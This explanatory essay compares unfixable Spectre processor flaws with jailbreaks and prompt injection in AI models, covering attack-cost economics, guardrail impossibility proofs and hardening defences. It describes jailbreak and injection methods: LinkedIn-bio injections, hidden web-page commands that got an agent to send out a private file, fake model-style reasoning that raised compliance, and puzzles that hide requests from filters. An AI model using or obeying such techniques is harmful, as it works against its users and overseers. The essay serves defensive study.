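# Raising the cost of attack on flaws that cannot be fixed, in processors and in AI models

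## The two flaws and what it means to raise the cost of an attack

Defenders who cannot remove a security flaw can still raise the cost of attack, which means making an attack take longer, fail more often, yield less or carry a greater chance of getting caught. Makers of processors and operating systems have had to do this since 2018 against Spectre, a family of flaws in the guesswork that makes modern chips fast. Developers of AI models face a problem that looks similar, because people keep finding inputs that make a safeguarded model do what its developer trained it not to do, and no training method has yet prevented this. Whether AI developers can borrow from the processor defences depends on how alike the two flaws are.

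### How a processor comes to leak a secret

A processor works much faster than the memory that feeds it. When a program reaches a fork (if this value is below 100, do one thing, otherwise do another) and the value has not yet arrived from main memory, waiting for it can take several hundred clock cycles. The processor instead guesses which way the fork will go, mostly from what happened on earlier passes, saves a checkpoint and runs ahead along the guessed path. If the guess was right, it keeps the work. Otherwise it returns to the checkpoint and discards the work, having lost little more time than it would have by waiting. This practice is called speculative execution. Paul Kocher, who helped to discover Spectre, told a 2018 workshop that the technique was then almost 30 years old, and that chips without it and similar optimisations would probably be noticeably slower, according to the National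 Academies' *Workshop Context and the Story of Spectre*.

When a processor discards work done on a wrong path, it restores everything that the program can see, so hardware designers long assumed that the discarded work was harmless. But the data fetched on that path stay in the cache, a small, fast memory close to the core, and reading them from there is faster than reading from main memory. This difference in timing is a side channel, an unintended signal from which an attacker can infer a secret. *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (Randal, 2023) traces the idea to the mid-1950s, when eavesdroppers recorded the clicking of mechanical cipher machines and learned enough from the sound to break the cipher.

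Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018), in *Spectre Attacks*, showed that an attacker can steer the processor's guess and then read the traces. Researchers call this a transient execution attack because the processor runs the instructions that leak the data, then discards their results. Behrens (2022), in *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks*, adapts an earlier published outline to describe all such attacks in four stages: mistrain, mispredict, transmit and receive.

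The textbook example uses a bounds check. Many programs hold a list and return items by number. A careful program first checks that the number is not past the end of the list, because the memory beyond it may hold data the requester should not see. The attacker mistrains the processor by sending valid requests until the predictor predicts that the check will pass, then asks for an item far past the end. Before the list's length has arrived from memory, the processor wrongly predicts that the check will pass and reads what is there, perhaps a fragment of a password. The next instruction uses that fragment to choose which part of memory to fetch, so the entry left in the cache depends on the secret. When the list's length arrives, the check fails and the processor discards the work, but the cache entry remains. The attacker then times reads from memory and works out the secret from which one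 comes back fast.

The program in this story contains no programming error. *Meltdown and Spectre*, the discoverers' website, even warns that the safety checks recommended as good practice may make a program more susceptible to attack.

Before 2018, side-channel attacks could observe only computations that a program really performed. *Spectre is here to stay* (2019) stresses that the new attacks also leak data from computations that should never have happened, which endangers data the program was not using at the time. The attacker must run code on the same processor as the victim, but this is common because cloud customers share machines and browsers run scripts from every site their users visit. Kocher and colleagues wrote a program in JavaScript, the language of web pages, that read data from the memory of the browser running it.

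### Meltdown and Spectre

Researchers disclosed a related flaw, Meltdown, in the same week of January 2018. The public has tended to treat the two as one, but the difference matters a good deal to defenders.

The processor is supposed to stop ordinary programs from reading memory that belongs to the operating system. The affected chips, chiefly Intel's, did block the forbidden read, but only after passing the data to later instructions, which left traces of it in the cache. In *Meltdown*, Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2018) used these traces to read the operating system's entire memory from an unprivileged program, without relying on any software bug.

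*A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (Canella, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2018) sorts the whole family of attacks by what triggers the discarded instructions. The trigger is a wrong prediction in Spectre-type attacks and a faulting instruction, one that the processor has to refuse, in Meltdown-type attacks. A chip designer can block Meltdown-type leaks by having the chip pass on a dummy value in place of the forbidden data, as AMD's processors already did and newer Intel chips now do. This does not stop Spectre, because the victim program is allowed to read its own memory and the attacker steers it into doing so at the wrong moment. Canella and colleagues liken this to a "confused deputy", the security engineer's term for a trusted party whom an outsider tricks into misusing its authority.

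Later evidence supports this distinction. Behrens examined eight Intel and AMD processors released between 2014 and 2021. Linux, the operating system in the study, needed its Meltdown defence, which slows the machine, on only two of them, both Intel designs from before the discovery. It applied defences against the bounds-check attack on all eight. Researchers have continued to find new Spectre attacks. In August 2026 Daniël Trujillo and Mengjia Yan of MIT presented one that got past Spectre defences on Intel and AMD chips. In half of their attempts on an AMD machine, they copied the file that holds a Linux system's scrambled root password, as MIT News reported in *New type of attack can slip past the defenses*. AMD then released a patch. The same month, *Spectre on RISC-V Silicon* (2026) showed the same problem in commercial chips that use RISC-V, a newer, open architecture that many engineers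 had thought too simple to be vulnerable.

Experts describe the root cause slightly differently. Schneier, in *The Effects of the Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities*, describes Meltdown as a conventional design mistake and Spectre as a flaw in the concept of speculative execution. Kocher, at the 2018 workshop, likewise refused to call Spectre a bug, because speculative execution works as designed and the design is the problem. Randal accepts that the features do what their designers intended but locates the flaw in how manufacturers have implemented them, which leaves more room for a better chip some day. There is less disagreement about the chips people can buy, since even Randal judged in 2023 that they had little protection against Spectre.

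### Inputs that make an AI model misbehave

An AI model learns statistical boundaries between one thing and another from examples, rather than following rules written out by a programmer. ARI's *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, a briefing for policymakers from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, explains this with a model that separates dogs from cats. Training draws a line across a chart with ear pointiness on one axis and pupil shape on the other, and the model labels each new animal by the side on which it falls. Real images need millions of dimensions instead of two, but the principle and the weakness are the same. The line is only an approximation, so someone who looks for places where it is wrong will find them.

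An adversarial example is an input altered, often slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. In a harmless case, someone shifts the colour values in a photograph of a dog by amounts too small to see, and the model labels it a cat. In a more worrying case, also in ARI's briefing, researchers put specially designed stickers on a stop sign, and a self-driving car's vision system failed to recognise the sign, though people still could.

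A large language model, the kind of model behind a chatbot, produces text by repeatedly choosing the next word or word fragment from a vocabulary of roughly 100,000. ARI argues that such a model is therefore also a classifier, with far more categories than dog and cat, and that unusual wording can carry it across a boundary just as altered pixels can. One boundary developers most want to hold separates requests the model should answer from requests it should refuse. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help it was trained or configured to refuse. For example, if a school's homework assistant must never write a pupil's essay, it is a mild jailbreak when a pupil gets the essay by claiming it is a sample for the teacher. This takes no technical skill, which fits what Lennart Meincke of the Wharton School and colleagues report from tests on models from three leading AI companies. In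 Penn Today's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards*, Meincke describes basic persuasion techniques as enough to get past protections.

A universal jailbreak is one strategy that works across most forbidden requests in a domain, as if the pupil's trick worked for equations, translations and test answers as well as essays. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has found universal jailbreaks in every system it examined, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. For some models and categories, however, its experts need more and more time to find one.

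A prompt injection targets the model's user. It consists of instructions hidden in material the model reads, which the model obeys as if the user had given them. Cameron Mattis, an executive at the payments company Stripe, added a line to his LinkedIn profile asking any language model to include a recipe for flan in its message. NDTV reported that he then received a recruiter's email with a job opportunity and the recipe. *LinkedIn user hides AI prompt injection in bio*, published by Tom's Hardware, describes a software developer who got recruiters' bots to write in mock Old English and say "My Lord". Nobody was harmed, but in both cases a stranger used text to take control of a tool that was working for somebody else.

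### Fixes, mitigations and attack cost

A fix removes the cause of a flaw, so the attack no longer works, however much effort the attacker makes. The dummy value in newer chips is a fix for Meltdown. A mitigation leaves the cause in place but makes attacks harder, slower, riskier or less rewarding. People often confuse the two, partly because software companies tend to call every update a patch. Attack cost is the time, skill, money and computing an attacker needs to succeed once, plus the risk of being caught. Attack cost is most of what a defender can influence, because a fix for Spectre would require new processors, and Kocher thought in 2018 that manufacturers might keep making vulnerable designs for up to 30 years.

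Whether a given cost is high enough depends on what the attacker stands to gain. Economists have long treated computer crime as a calculation of this sort; Kshetri (2006), in *The simple economics of cybercrimes*, assessed the costs and benefits from the cybercriminal's side as a guide to how much a potential victim should invest in protection. In its simplest form, a calculating attacker goes ahead only if

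*p* × *V* > *C* + *q* × *F*

where *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, *V* is the value of success to the attacker, *C* is the cost of the attempt, *q* is the chance of getting caught and *F* is the penalty that follows. The product *q* × *F* is the expected penalty.

Take some invented numbers. An attempt succeeds one time in ten and success is worth $50,000, so the expected gain is $5,000. The attempt costs $2,000. The attacker has a 5% chance of getting caught and would then lose $20,000, an expected penalty of $1,000. Since $5,000 is more than $3,000, the attack makes sense. The defender has several ways to change that:

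| Invented case | Expected gain | Cost of attempt | Expected penalty | Worth attacking? | Spending per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $5,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 | Yes | $30,000 |
| Difficulty: chance of success falls to 5% | $2,500 | $2,000 | $1,000 | No | $60,000 |
| Expense: cost rises to $4,500 | $5,000 | $4,500 | $1,000 | No | $55,000 |
| Risk: chance of getting caught rises to 20% | $5,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 | No | $60,000 |

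The last column connects the inequality to attack cost. An attacker who succeeds one time in ten needs ten attempts on average. Each attempt costs $3,000, including the expected penalty, so each success costs an average of $30,000. This assumes that attempts are independent and that an attacker who is caught can keep trying. The attack loses money on average once the cost per success exceeds the $50,000 prize.

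ARI names three levers, difficulty, expense and risk, and gives examples of how each works. If a system also checks the device and network a password comes from, a stolen password is of little use, which lowers *p*. A fraudster who wants to cheat an unemployment insurance scheme on a large scale has to buy false identities and forge pay slips, which raises *C*. A burglar can easily break a window, but one who does it repeatedly faces alarms and the police, which raises *q*. In practice the levers overlap, since a more difficult attack usually takes longer as well. The inequality also contains *V*, which none of the three levers changes. A defender can lower *V* by keeping the most valuable secrets somewhere else, and in the invented case halving *V* would deter the attacker as surely as halving *p*.

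The risk of punishment is a weak deterrent against Spectre attacks. Spectre's discoverers warned that an attack leaves no traces in traditional log files, so *q* may be close to zero regardless of the law. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers is better placed, because it receives every request and can review them afterwards. Even so, ARI finds that layers of safeguards around a model raise the difficulty and cost of an attack without raising the risk of punishment.

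The simple form also fits real attacks poorly in two other ways. First, some attackers want things that the usual prices don't cover. If *V* in the example were $5 million instead of $50,000, a defender who could only lower the chance of success would have to get it below 0.06% to make the attack unprofitable, and someone intent on mass harm may not weigh profit at all. Second, attackers can reuse what others discover. Whoever finds a universal jailbreak or writes a working Spectre attack pays the full cost of the search, while anyone who later obtains a copy pays almost nothing until the defender responds.

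### How close the comparison is

The two flaws are most alike in their cause. A processor is fast because it executes instructions before confirming that they are needed, and a language model is useful because it responds to requests that nobody foresaw, using boundaries that are only approximately right. Removing the guessing or the flexibility would remove the flaw, but also most of what people bought the product for. The likeness is less clear in who is harmed and how. A Spectre attack gives one party's secret to another who has no right to it, so a defender can at least try to keep the two apart. A jailbroken chatbot gives its own user information that the model already contains. This need not involve any other customer's data, and if the information is dangerous, the people who may suffer are outsiders who never used the system. Prompt injection is closer to the processor case. Like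 a victim program on a shared chip, an assistant that can read a company's mail has access to other people's secrets, and an outsider can steer it into misusing that access. ARI points out that hijacked agents with access to business or government systems can leak sensitive data or issue false commands.

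## Why neither flaw has a complete fix

Switching off speculation would in principle fix Spectre, because the processor would make no guesses for an attacker to mislead. Most processors offer no way to do this, so the people protecting existing machines in 2018 needed a software defence. In *Spectre is here to stay*, Ross Mcilroy and four colleagues at Google described the defences they had tried in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and concluded that no known software defence was comprehensive. Their case is partly mathematical and partly based on engineering experience, and the two parts support different claims.

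### What the Google team proved

The mathematics concerns timing differences that reveal a processor's hidden state, such as which data are in the cache and which way recent branches went. A program needs a clock to measure these differences.

*Spectre is here to stay* proves that giving programs a coarser clock only delays an attacker. On a 3 GHz processor, data in the nearest cache may arrive 3 nanoseconds sooner than data in the next one, while the clocks that programming languages offer typically tick once every 1,000 nanoseconds. But if a program repeats the same operation, the differences add up to a full tick after some 330 repetitions. A clock ten times coarser requires ten times as many repetitions.

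The team then argues, less formally, that an attacker can expose nearly every optimisation in this way. An optimisation that makes programs a certain percentage faster must keep working however long they run, so the attacker can trigger it as often as necessary. If the processor waited in order to hide the time it had saved, it would lose the speedup. Unlike most impossibility results, this one also gives a measure of the attacker's effort, which is the number of repetitions the attack needs.

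Software can still help against Spectre. The same paper includes a sketch of a proof that one software defence stops the bounds-check attack. The compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions, adds a value that is 1 while the processor is on the right path and becomes 0 after a wrong guess. The program multiplies every memory address by this value before reading from it. After a wrong guess, the processor can therefore read only address 0, which holds nothing secret. The proof holds for a simplified single-core processor and does not cover attacks that use other kinds of guess.

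### What rests on experience

The team based its pessimistic conclusion on attacking and defending real software. It built working demonstrations of all the variants then known. One in C++ read more than 1,000 bytes a second with 99.99% accuracy, and one in JavaScript read more than 10 bytes a second with a coarse clock. The team concluded that, in most programming languages with a clock and on most processors of the day, someone could write an apparently legal program that reads everything in its address space, the memory the hardware lets it reach.

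Their defences slowed programs down and did not stop every attack. When they placed a barrier against speculation at every branch, a JavaScript benchmark took 2.8 times as long, and variant 4 still worked. In this variant, the processor wrongly predicts that a read does not depend on an earlier, unfinished write, and so reads an out-of-date value. It "defeats everything we could think of", the team wrote. They would have had to redesign much of their compiler to protect just one part of it, perhaps over years, with no guarantee of covering every case. An engineer also once accidentally removed some of the defences by adding an optimisation to V8, and nobody noticed the connection. Chrome's developers turned to process isolation instead.

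All this is strong evidence about what skilled engineers could achieve on the chips of 2018, but it does not prove that a complete defence is impossible. The paper reports only that there were no *known* comprehensive defences.

### Why new variants keep appearing

Later research has given little reason to revise that judgement. Randal surveyed the hundreds of papers published by 2023 and found a structural reason for the disappointing results. Any predictor could potentially send the processor down a wrong path, and any hidden state that programs share could carry the secret out. The survey lists seven triggers and thirteen channels, which make 91 possible pairs, though some may not work in practice.

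A defence that closes one channel leaves the rest open. Several groups designed processors that would hide changes to the cache until the processor's guess had proved right. Other researchers then showed that the hiding caused delays, which an attacker could measure. A later processor, GhostMinion, was designed to solve this problem, but another group found a variant of the attack that got past it too. In *Evolution of Defenses against Transient-Execution Attacks*, Canella, Pudukotai Dinakarrao and colleagues (2020) judged that nobody is likely to eliminate such channels while programs share any resource.

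Randal finds that only ending speculation removes every variant. Canella and colleagues call the resulting loss of speed "prohibitive", which is the usual view, but Randal objects that hardly anyone has measured it. Randal's survey names ten papers that dismiss the option without measurements, including the original Spectre paper, which Canella and colleagues cite in support. It names only two that measured the slowdown, and both found it comparable to that of other Spectre defences.

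Two papers are not many, and "comparable" is a loose term, because the slowdowns Randal quotes for other defences range from under 10% to 440%. But the objection is fair, because engineers ruled out the only complete fix largely on an estimate that few of them had checked. Randal thinks the best results so far come from a compromise, in which the processor stops guessing only where an instruction might access secret data.

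A processor without speculative execution would be free of Spectre, though still open to older side-channel attacks. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to refuse every request. Researchers have therefore asked whether a model can be both useful and secure, and several have tried to prove that it cannot.

### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Many developers place a filter in front of a model. The filter is a smaller program that reads each request and blocks the bad ones, and it is only practical if it uses much less computing power than the model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this difference in computing power can be enough to defeat the filter.

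The proof relies on a time-lock puzzle, which hides a message that anyone can read, but only after a set amount of computing. One kind uses repeated squaring. For example, starting with 2 and squaring ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 35 each time, gives 16. Someone who knows that 35 is 5 × 7 can use a rule of number theory to skip most of the squarings. The saving grows with the number of squarings, and a million can be reduced to a few dozen steps. Anyone can factor 35, so everyone can use this shortcut. But if 35 is replaced by a number hundreds of digits long, only the person who made that number knows its factors, so they can set the puzzle quickly while others take a long time to solve it.

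Ball and colleagues put a forbidden request inside a puzzle that takes time to solve, and hide the puzzle in the random choices used to generate an innocent-looking prompt. The model runs long enough to solve the puzzle and carry out the request, but a filter that runs significantly faster than the model can neither solve the puzzle nor detect that the prompt contains one.

In this setting, an attacker can produce such a prompt in about the same time as an innocent one. But the setting is artificial. The researchers built a model that looks for hidden puzzles and follows the instructions it finds in them, and they concede that its behaviour may be contrived. They proved that there are some models that no fast filter can protect. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* extends the result to every filter-based system, which is more than the theorem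 supports. Quanta also describes a practical follow-up in which other researchers exploited the same gap in power to get forbidden answers from several commercial chatbots.

Ball and colleagues answer the charge of artificiality with an example. In 2016 someone stole more than $60 million by exploiting a weakness in contracts on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network. Programmers had once regarded the weakness as a theoretical curiosity.

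The theorem covers only filters that stand outside the model and cannot see how it works, so it does not apply to safety that developers build into the model itself. Developers can also filter the model's answers instead of the requests. Ball and colleagues prove that these output filters have limits too, even when they have more computing power than the model, but the proof applies only where the harm in an answer is hard to recognise. An example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. They note that an output filter is trivial to construct where harm is easy to recognise.

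### Arguments from logic

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) that some prompts will get past any set of guardrails, whatever the design of the system. He adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, according to which no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth.

Vassilev observes that a policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt with a harmless sentence about the weather. For any number *n*, only finitely many programs are *n* bits or shorter, and each prints at most one prompt, so infinitely many forbidden prompts can be printed only by programs longer than *n* bits. If a checker could prove that one of these prompts requires such a long program, a simple program could search through all possible proofs, find that one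 and print the prompt. For a large enough *n*, this search program is itself shorter than *n* bits, which contradicts what was proved. So for such an *n*, the checker can never prove that any of these prompts requires a program longer than *n* bits, although they all do.

Vassilev's last step, the inference that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, is doubtful. The checker fails to prove a fact about the length of programs, but a guardrail does not need that fact to block a prompt. The theorem also applies to a guardrail that refuses everything, even though such a guardrail lets no forbidden prompt through.

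Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, consider a guard that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. They prove that, for a model that can produce any text, such a guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some procedure can always correctly tell whether an output is forbidden. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, but a ban on any program that would ever delete a user's files is not, because no procedure can predict what every program will do. Under a policy like that, a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) similarly shows that no guardrail for AI agents, which are models that act on a computer, can block every dangerous program an agent might run without also blocking some safe ones.

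Amer and colleagues point out that their theorem sets no minimum for the average error. A guard that misjudges infinitely many texts could still rarely misjudge one that somebody actually sends.

### Why an existence proof sets no price

Every combination lock has a combination that opens it, whether the lock has three digits or thirty. A thief needs at most 1,000 tries to open a three-digit lock, but a machine making a billion tries a second could need about 30 trillion years to open a thirty-digit one. The proof that a combination exists is the same for both locks, so it doesn't help a buyer choose between them.

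Likewise, the logical arguments about guardrails do not establish how likely an attempt is to succeed or what resources it requires. Vassilev recognises this and notes that his proof does not show attackers how to find the prompts. In a June 2026 NIST news release, he describes the goal as a state in which the "cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". To reach it, he recommends that developers search constantly for new jailbreaks, update their guardrails whenever they find one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

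This is sensible advice even for someone who rejects the theorem, because the UK's AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. It is also demanding. Vassilev warns that once hackers find a weakness in one company's system, someone usually soon exploits it in others. An attack therefore has to take too much effort for even the most capable attacker.

### Models that judge by style

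Only measurement can show how much effort attacks take. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how often several attacks succeed and investigated why.

A language model receives everything as one stream of text, including the developer's instructions, the user's request, the model's own reasoning and any web pages it has fetched. Markers called role tags show where each part comes from, and developers train models to give the parts different authority. For example, a user may give orders, while a web page should only supply information. The researchers tested whether models keep track of the tags by wrapping each of several passages of ordinary web text in five different tags in turn, then training a small detector to identify the tag from the model's internal state. Because the passages were the same under every tag, the detector could rely only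 on the tags' effect on that state.

The researchers tested the detector on a conversation about gardening. On average, it gave the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning when the tags were correct, 83% when there were no tags, and 85% when the entire conversation was tagged as the user's words. The model was evidently classifying the text by its style. Four models showed the same tendency with text written in the style of a user. Even when the tags marked this text as a tool's output, the detector put the probability that it came from a user at 76% to 88%.

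Attackers benefit from this confusion. In 1,000 attempts, Ye and colleagues hid a command in a web page to get an agent to send a private file to an outsider. The success rate rose from 2% where the command registered least as a user's to 70% where it registered most as one. In another experiment, they added fake reasoning, written in the model's own style, to forbidden requests. Six models complied about 60% of the time, compared with at most 4% for the bare requests and for standard jailbreaks. Absurd justifications worked almost as well as plausible ones. Rewording the fake reasoning to keep its argument but remove its style cut the success rate from 61% to 10%.

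These attacks took little effort because each needed a single message or web page, the researchers automated the writing, and none required access to the model's inner workings. The measurements cover only six OpenAI models from 2025 and, for the work with the detector, four models of moderate size. Ye and Cui have since seen similar results with models from Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to an extract from MIT Technology Review in Slashdot's *A Fundamental Flaw Leaves LLMs Strikingly Vulnerable To Attack*. Ye suggests there that the problem may be "fundamentally unsolvable". The paper does not make that claim, and leaves the design of firmer boundaries between roles as an open question.

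### The case for a better architecture

People who expect a real fix can point to the telephone network. Exchanges used to take commands over the same line that carried voices, so a caller could control them by whistling the right tones. Schneier (2024) recounts in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* that the flaw remained until AT&T redesigned its switches. In the 1980s, a new standard called SS7 moved the commands to a separate channel, and whistling stopped working. Schneier regards prompt injection as a similar case of mixing data with commands.

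Researchers are trying to build a comparable separation into language models. Some mark the source of a text throughout, not only at its start. Others add a marker of the source to the model's internal representation of each word, or train the model to treat sources differently. Ye and colleagues propose their detector as a test for such methods, since it could show whether a model has learned to tell sources apart or has only memorised more attacks.

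None of the proofs rules out success. Ball and colleagues even argue for work inside the model, because they conclude that outside filters cannot make it safe. The practical difficulty, which AT&T did not face, is that an assistant has to understand a web page to summarise it, and whatever it understands can influence what it does next. A telephone exchange can carry a conversation without understanding it.

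Separation would also help less against jailbreaks than against prompt injection. In a prompt injection, the instructions come from someone without the authority to give them, and a model that reliably identified their source could ignore them. Some jailbreaks also depend on impersonation, such as a user's message that passes for the developer's instructions. In many others, the user is who they appear to be and the request itself is the problem, so the model still has to judge what the words mean.

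For agents, Amer and colleagues favour controlling actions over judging text. They prove that a monitor can enforce a rule exactly if the rule names the harmful actions and the monitor sees each action in time to stop it. Such a monitor could stop every message to an address outside the company, even if an attacker had complete control of the model. It would not help when a chatbot gives its own user dangerous information, because the harm is in the answer itself.

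## Hardening the vulnerable part: speculation barriers and adversarial training

Engineers could not remove speculation from processors, but from 2018 they had three main ways to change the code around the dangerous guesses. Barrier instructions make the processor wait, retpolines replace a risky kind of jump, and speculative load hardening blanks out data that the processor reads on a wrong path. AI developers harden the vulnerable part of their systems by training a model on attacks.

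### Barriers

A speculation barrier is an instruction that stops the processor from running later instructions until it has finished the earlier ones. The usual one on Intel chips is LFENCE. To stop the textbook attack, a programmer or compiler puts a barrier just after the bounds check. The processor then has to wait for the list's length before it reads the requested item, so it never reads past the end. The program gives the same results but runs more slowly.

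Barriers mainly protect a program's forks, which are called conditional branches. A compiler can protect every fork by putting a barrier at the start of both paths, but this gives up most of the benefit of guessing. Carruth, a Google engineer, calls the effect on speed "catastrophic" in the design document *Speculative Load Hardening*. Microsoft therefore had its C++ compiler look for code that seemed vulnerable and place barriers only there. Carruth found that the compiler caught little beyond code that closely resembled the first published attacks.

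A barrier in the right place can also fail. Canella and colleagues put barriers after bounds checks on Intel and ARM chips and could still extract data. LFENCE stops later instructions from executing, but it does not stop some of the preparation for them, such as fetching instructions into the cache or powering up an arithmetic unit. This preparation leaves traces too. On AMD chips, LFENCE originally did not stop speculation unless the operating system changed a processor setting.

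### Retpolines

An indirect jump goes to an address that the program computes as it runs. For example, a drawing program may jump to its circle routine or its square routine, depending on which tool the user has picked. The processor predicts the destination from a table of past destinations. In Spectre variant 2, an attacker plants a misleading entry in this table, and the victim program briefly runs code at an address the attacker chose. Randal considers this more powerful in some ways than manipulating the prediction of a conditional branch, which has only two possible destinations.

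Google's defence, the retpoline (from "return" and "trampoline"), replaces an indirect jump with a call and a return, so that the processor uses a different predictor. Whenever a program calls a routine, the processor stores the address to return to on a short internal list, which it later uses to predict the return. The retpoline's call puts the address of a harmless endless loop on this list, and the code then replaces the return address in memory with the real destination. When the program reaches the return, the processor speculatively runs the loop, which is of no use to an attacker, until it has read the real destination.

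This works only if attackers cannot influence how the processor predicts returns, and researchers soon showed that attackers can. Some Intel chips also had a fallback: when the internal list ran empty, they used the table that retpolines were meant to avoid. Intel recommended refilling the list with harmless addresses each time the processor switched into the operating system.

In *RETBLEED*, Wikner and Razavi (2022) then broke the defence on fully patched Intel and AMD machines. They showed that under certain conditions the processor predicts returns the same way as indirect jumps, and that a program without special privileges can exploit many such returns in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Their attack read the kernel's memory at 219 bytes a second on an Intel chip and 3,900 on an AMD chip. Even at the slower rate, an attacker who knew where to look could read a 32-byte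 encryption key in less than a fifth of a second.

The repair partly reversed the original defence, retpolines, which had turned indirect jumps into returns. AMD replaced returns in the kernel with direct jumps to a protected return routine, while Intel switched on a hardware restriction on indirect jumps. SecurityWeek reported a slowdown of up to 28% from these measures.

AMD also had to abandon a lower-overhead version of the retpoline, which put a barrier before the jump. Intel found flaws in that version, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD CPUs See Less Than 10% Performance Drop From Revised Spectre-v2 Mitigations*, and AMD switched to the generic one.

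### Speculative load hardening

The V8 team's defence, which multiplies memory addresses by 1 or 0, is a simple form of speculative load hardening. Carruth designed a version for LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools. After each fork, an added instruction checks the condition again and sets a flag if the guess was wrong. The processor does not predict the outcome of this instruction, so the flag is reliable. On a wrong path, the program uses the flag to turn the address it reads from or the data it reads into a harmless constant.

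The processor can therefore continue to execute speculatively without reading a secret, whichever side channel an attacker uses. The compiler applies load hardening to the whole program, so nobody has to find the vulnerable code first. Load hardening also slows programs less than placing barriers everywhere. On a large server program at Google, barriers cut the number of requests handled per second by 62%, and load hardening cut it by 29%.

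Load hardening protects only against wrong guesses at conditional branches. Carruth listed other gaps from the start. The compiler leaves reads from some fixed locations unprotected to save time, and the method cannot protect a secret that the program fetched before the wrong guess. In 2021 Marco Patrignani and Marco Guarnieri used a formal model to confirm that such secrets could leak. They proposed a stronger form that also masks branch conditions and the addresses to which the program writes.

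The stronger form was also incomplete. In *Ultimate SLH*, Zhang, Barthe and colleagues exploited arithmetic that takes longer with some numbers than with others. With a program written for the purpose, they recovered a secret byte in 82% of runs without any defence and in 76% with strong load hardening. When they extended the defence to mask the inputs to such arithmetic, the attack recovered nothing in 10,000 runs. They concede that real software is unlikely to contain code like their example, but they note that researchers had pointed out a weakness in processor caches about ten years before anyone published a practical attack on it.

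*FSLH* (Blanco, Ducruet and colleagues, 2025) goes further, with a computer-checked proof that a program protected by load hardening leaks no more when run with speculation than the original program would leak without it. The hardened program may still leak through older side channels if the original did, but speculation does not add to the leakage.

Writing the proof showed that one selective form of the defence fails if it masks only the addresses of reads. On a wrong path, the program may write a secret into a public part of memory, where a later, apparently harmless read exposes it. The corrected defence masks the writes too. The proof covers only a small model language and wrong guesses at conditional branches, so it would not have ruled out Retbleed.

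### What it costs to harden everything

Randal collected published slowdowns for programs that use these defences throughout:

| Defence | Wrong guess it targets | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Barriers | Conditional branches | Up to 440% |
| Retpolines | Indirect jumps | 152% |
| Load hardening, original form | Conditional branches | 36% |
| Load hardening, strong form | Conditional branches | 127% |
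| Load hardening, ultimate form | Conditional branches | 165% |

These figures use different scales and come from different benchmarks. In Carruth's benchmarks, 36% means that the hardened programs did 36% less work in the same time, so the same job would take about 57% longer. The figures above 100% must measure extra time instead, because no program can lose more than 100% of its output. When Zhang and colleagues ran all the forms of load hardening on one set of programs, the differences between the forms were fairly small, and all were much faster than barriers. Much of the apparent jump from 36% to 127% therefore comes from differences in measurement rather than from the extra protection.

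Deployed systems rarely lose this much performance, because their developers apply the defences selectively. Intel's *Retpoline*, a guide for developers, advises them to evaluate ordinary applications carefully before adding the defence. An attack of this kind needs five elements, including a secret worth stealing and a way to refer to it, and fails if any is missing. In measurements that Canella and colleagues collected, retpolines reduced the performance of real server workloads by 5% to 10%.

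The overhead is even lower for cryptographic code, because its programmers already mark which data are secret and make sure that secrets do not affect which branches the program takes or which addresses it reads. The compiler can then mask only the data it reads into variables marked as public. According to Blanco and colleagues, this typically adds less than 1% overhead.

Selective hardening depends on choosing the right places to harden. In April 2018, a search tool flagged 736 suspicious places in the Linux kernel, when developers had protected about 15. Many of the 736 were false alarms, but the number of protected places grew to around 120 over the following year. Canella and colleagues also found 13 places where protection had been added and later removed, which suggested to them that the kernel's developers were unsure which places needed it.

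Code can also be hardened too much. Marinaro, Buiras and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Over-Protection*, tested code on two ARM processor designs and found that most of the hardening LLVM had added was unnecessary on them. One standard example of vulnerable code did not leak on either. Removing the hardening everywhere could still be unsafe, because the same code may leak on another chip. The researchers also confirmed a leak that LLVM's hardening did not stop.

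### Training a model on attacks against it

An AI model's boundary between dog and cat depends on millions of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted together, so a developer has no line of code after which to insert a barrier. To move the boundary away from an attacker's reach, developers use adversarial training, in which the model learns from altered examples labeled with the correct answers.

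Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard mathematical form:

min over *θ* of E [ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

Here *x* is an input, such as a photograph, and *y* is its correct label. The attacker adds an alteration *δ*, chosen from a set *S* of permitted alterations. The model's weights are *θ*, and the loss *L* measures how wrong the model is about the altered input *x* + *δ*. E is the average over all the pairs of inputs and labels that the model might be given. The inner maximum represents an attacker who looks for the most damaging alteration of each input, and the outer minimum represents a developer who looks for the weights that do best against this attacker.

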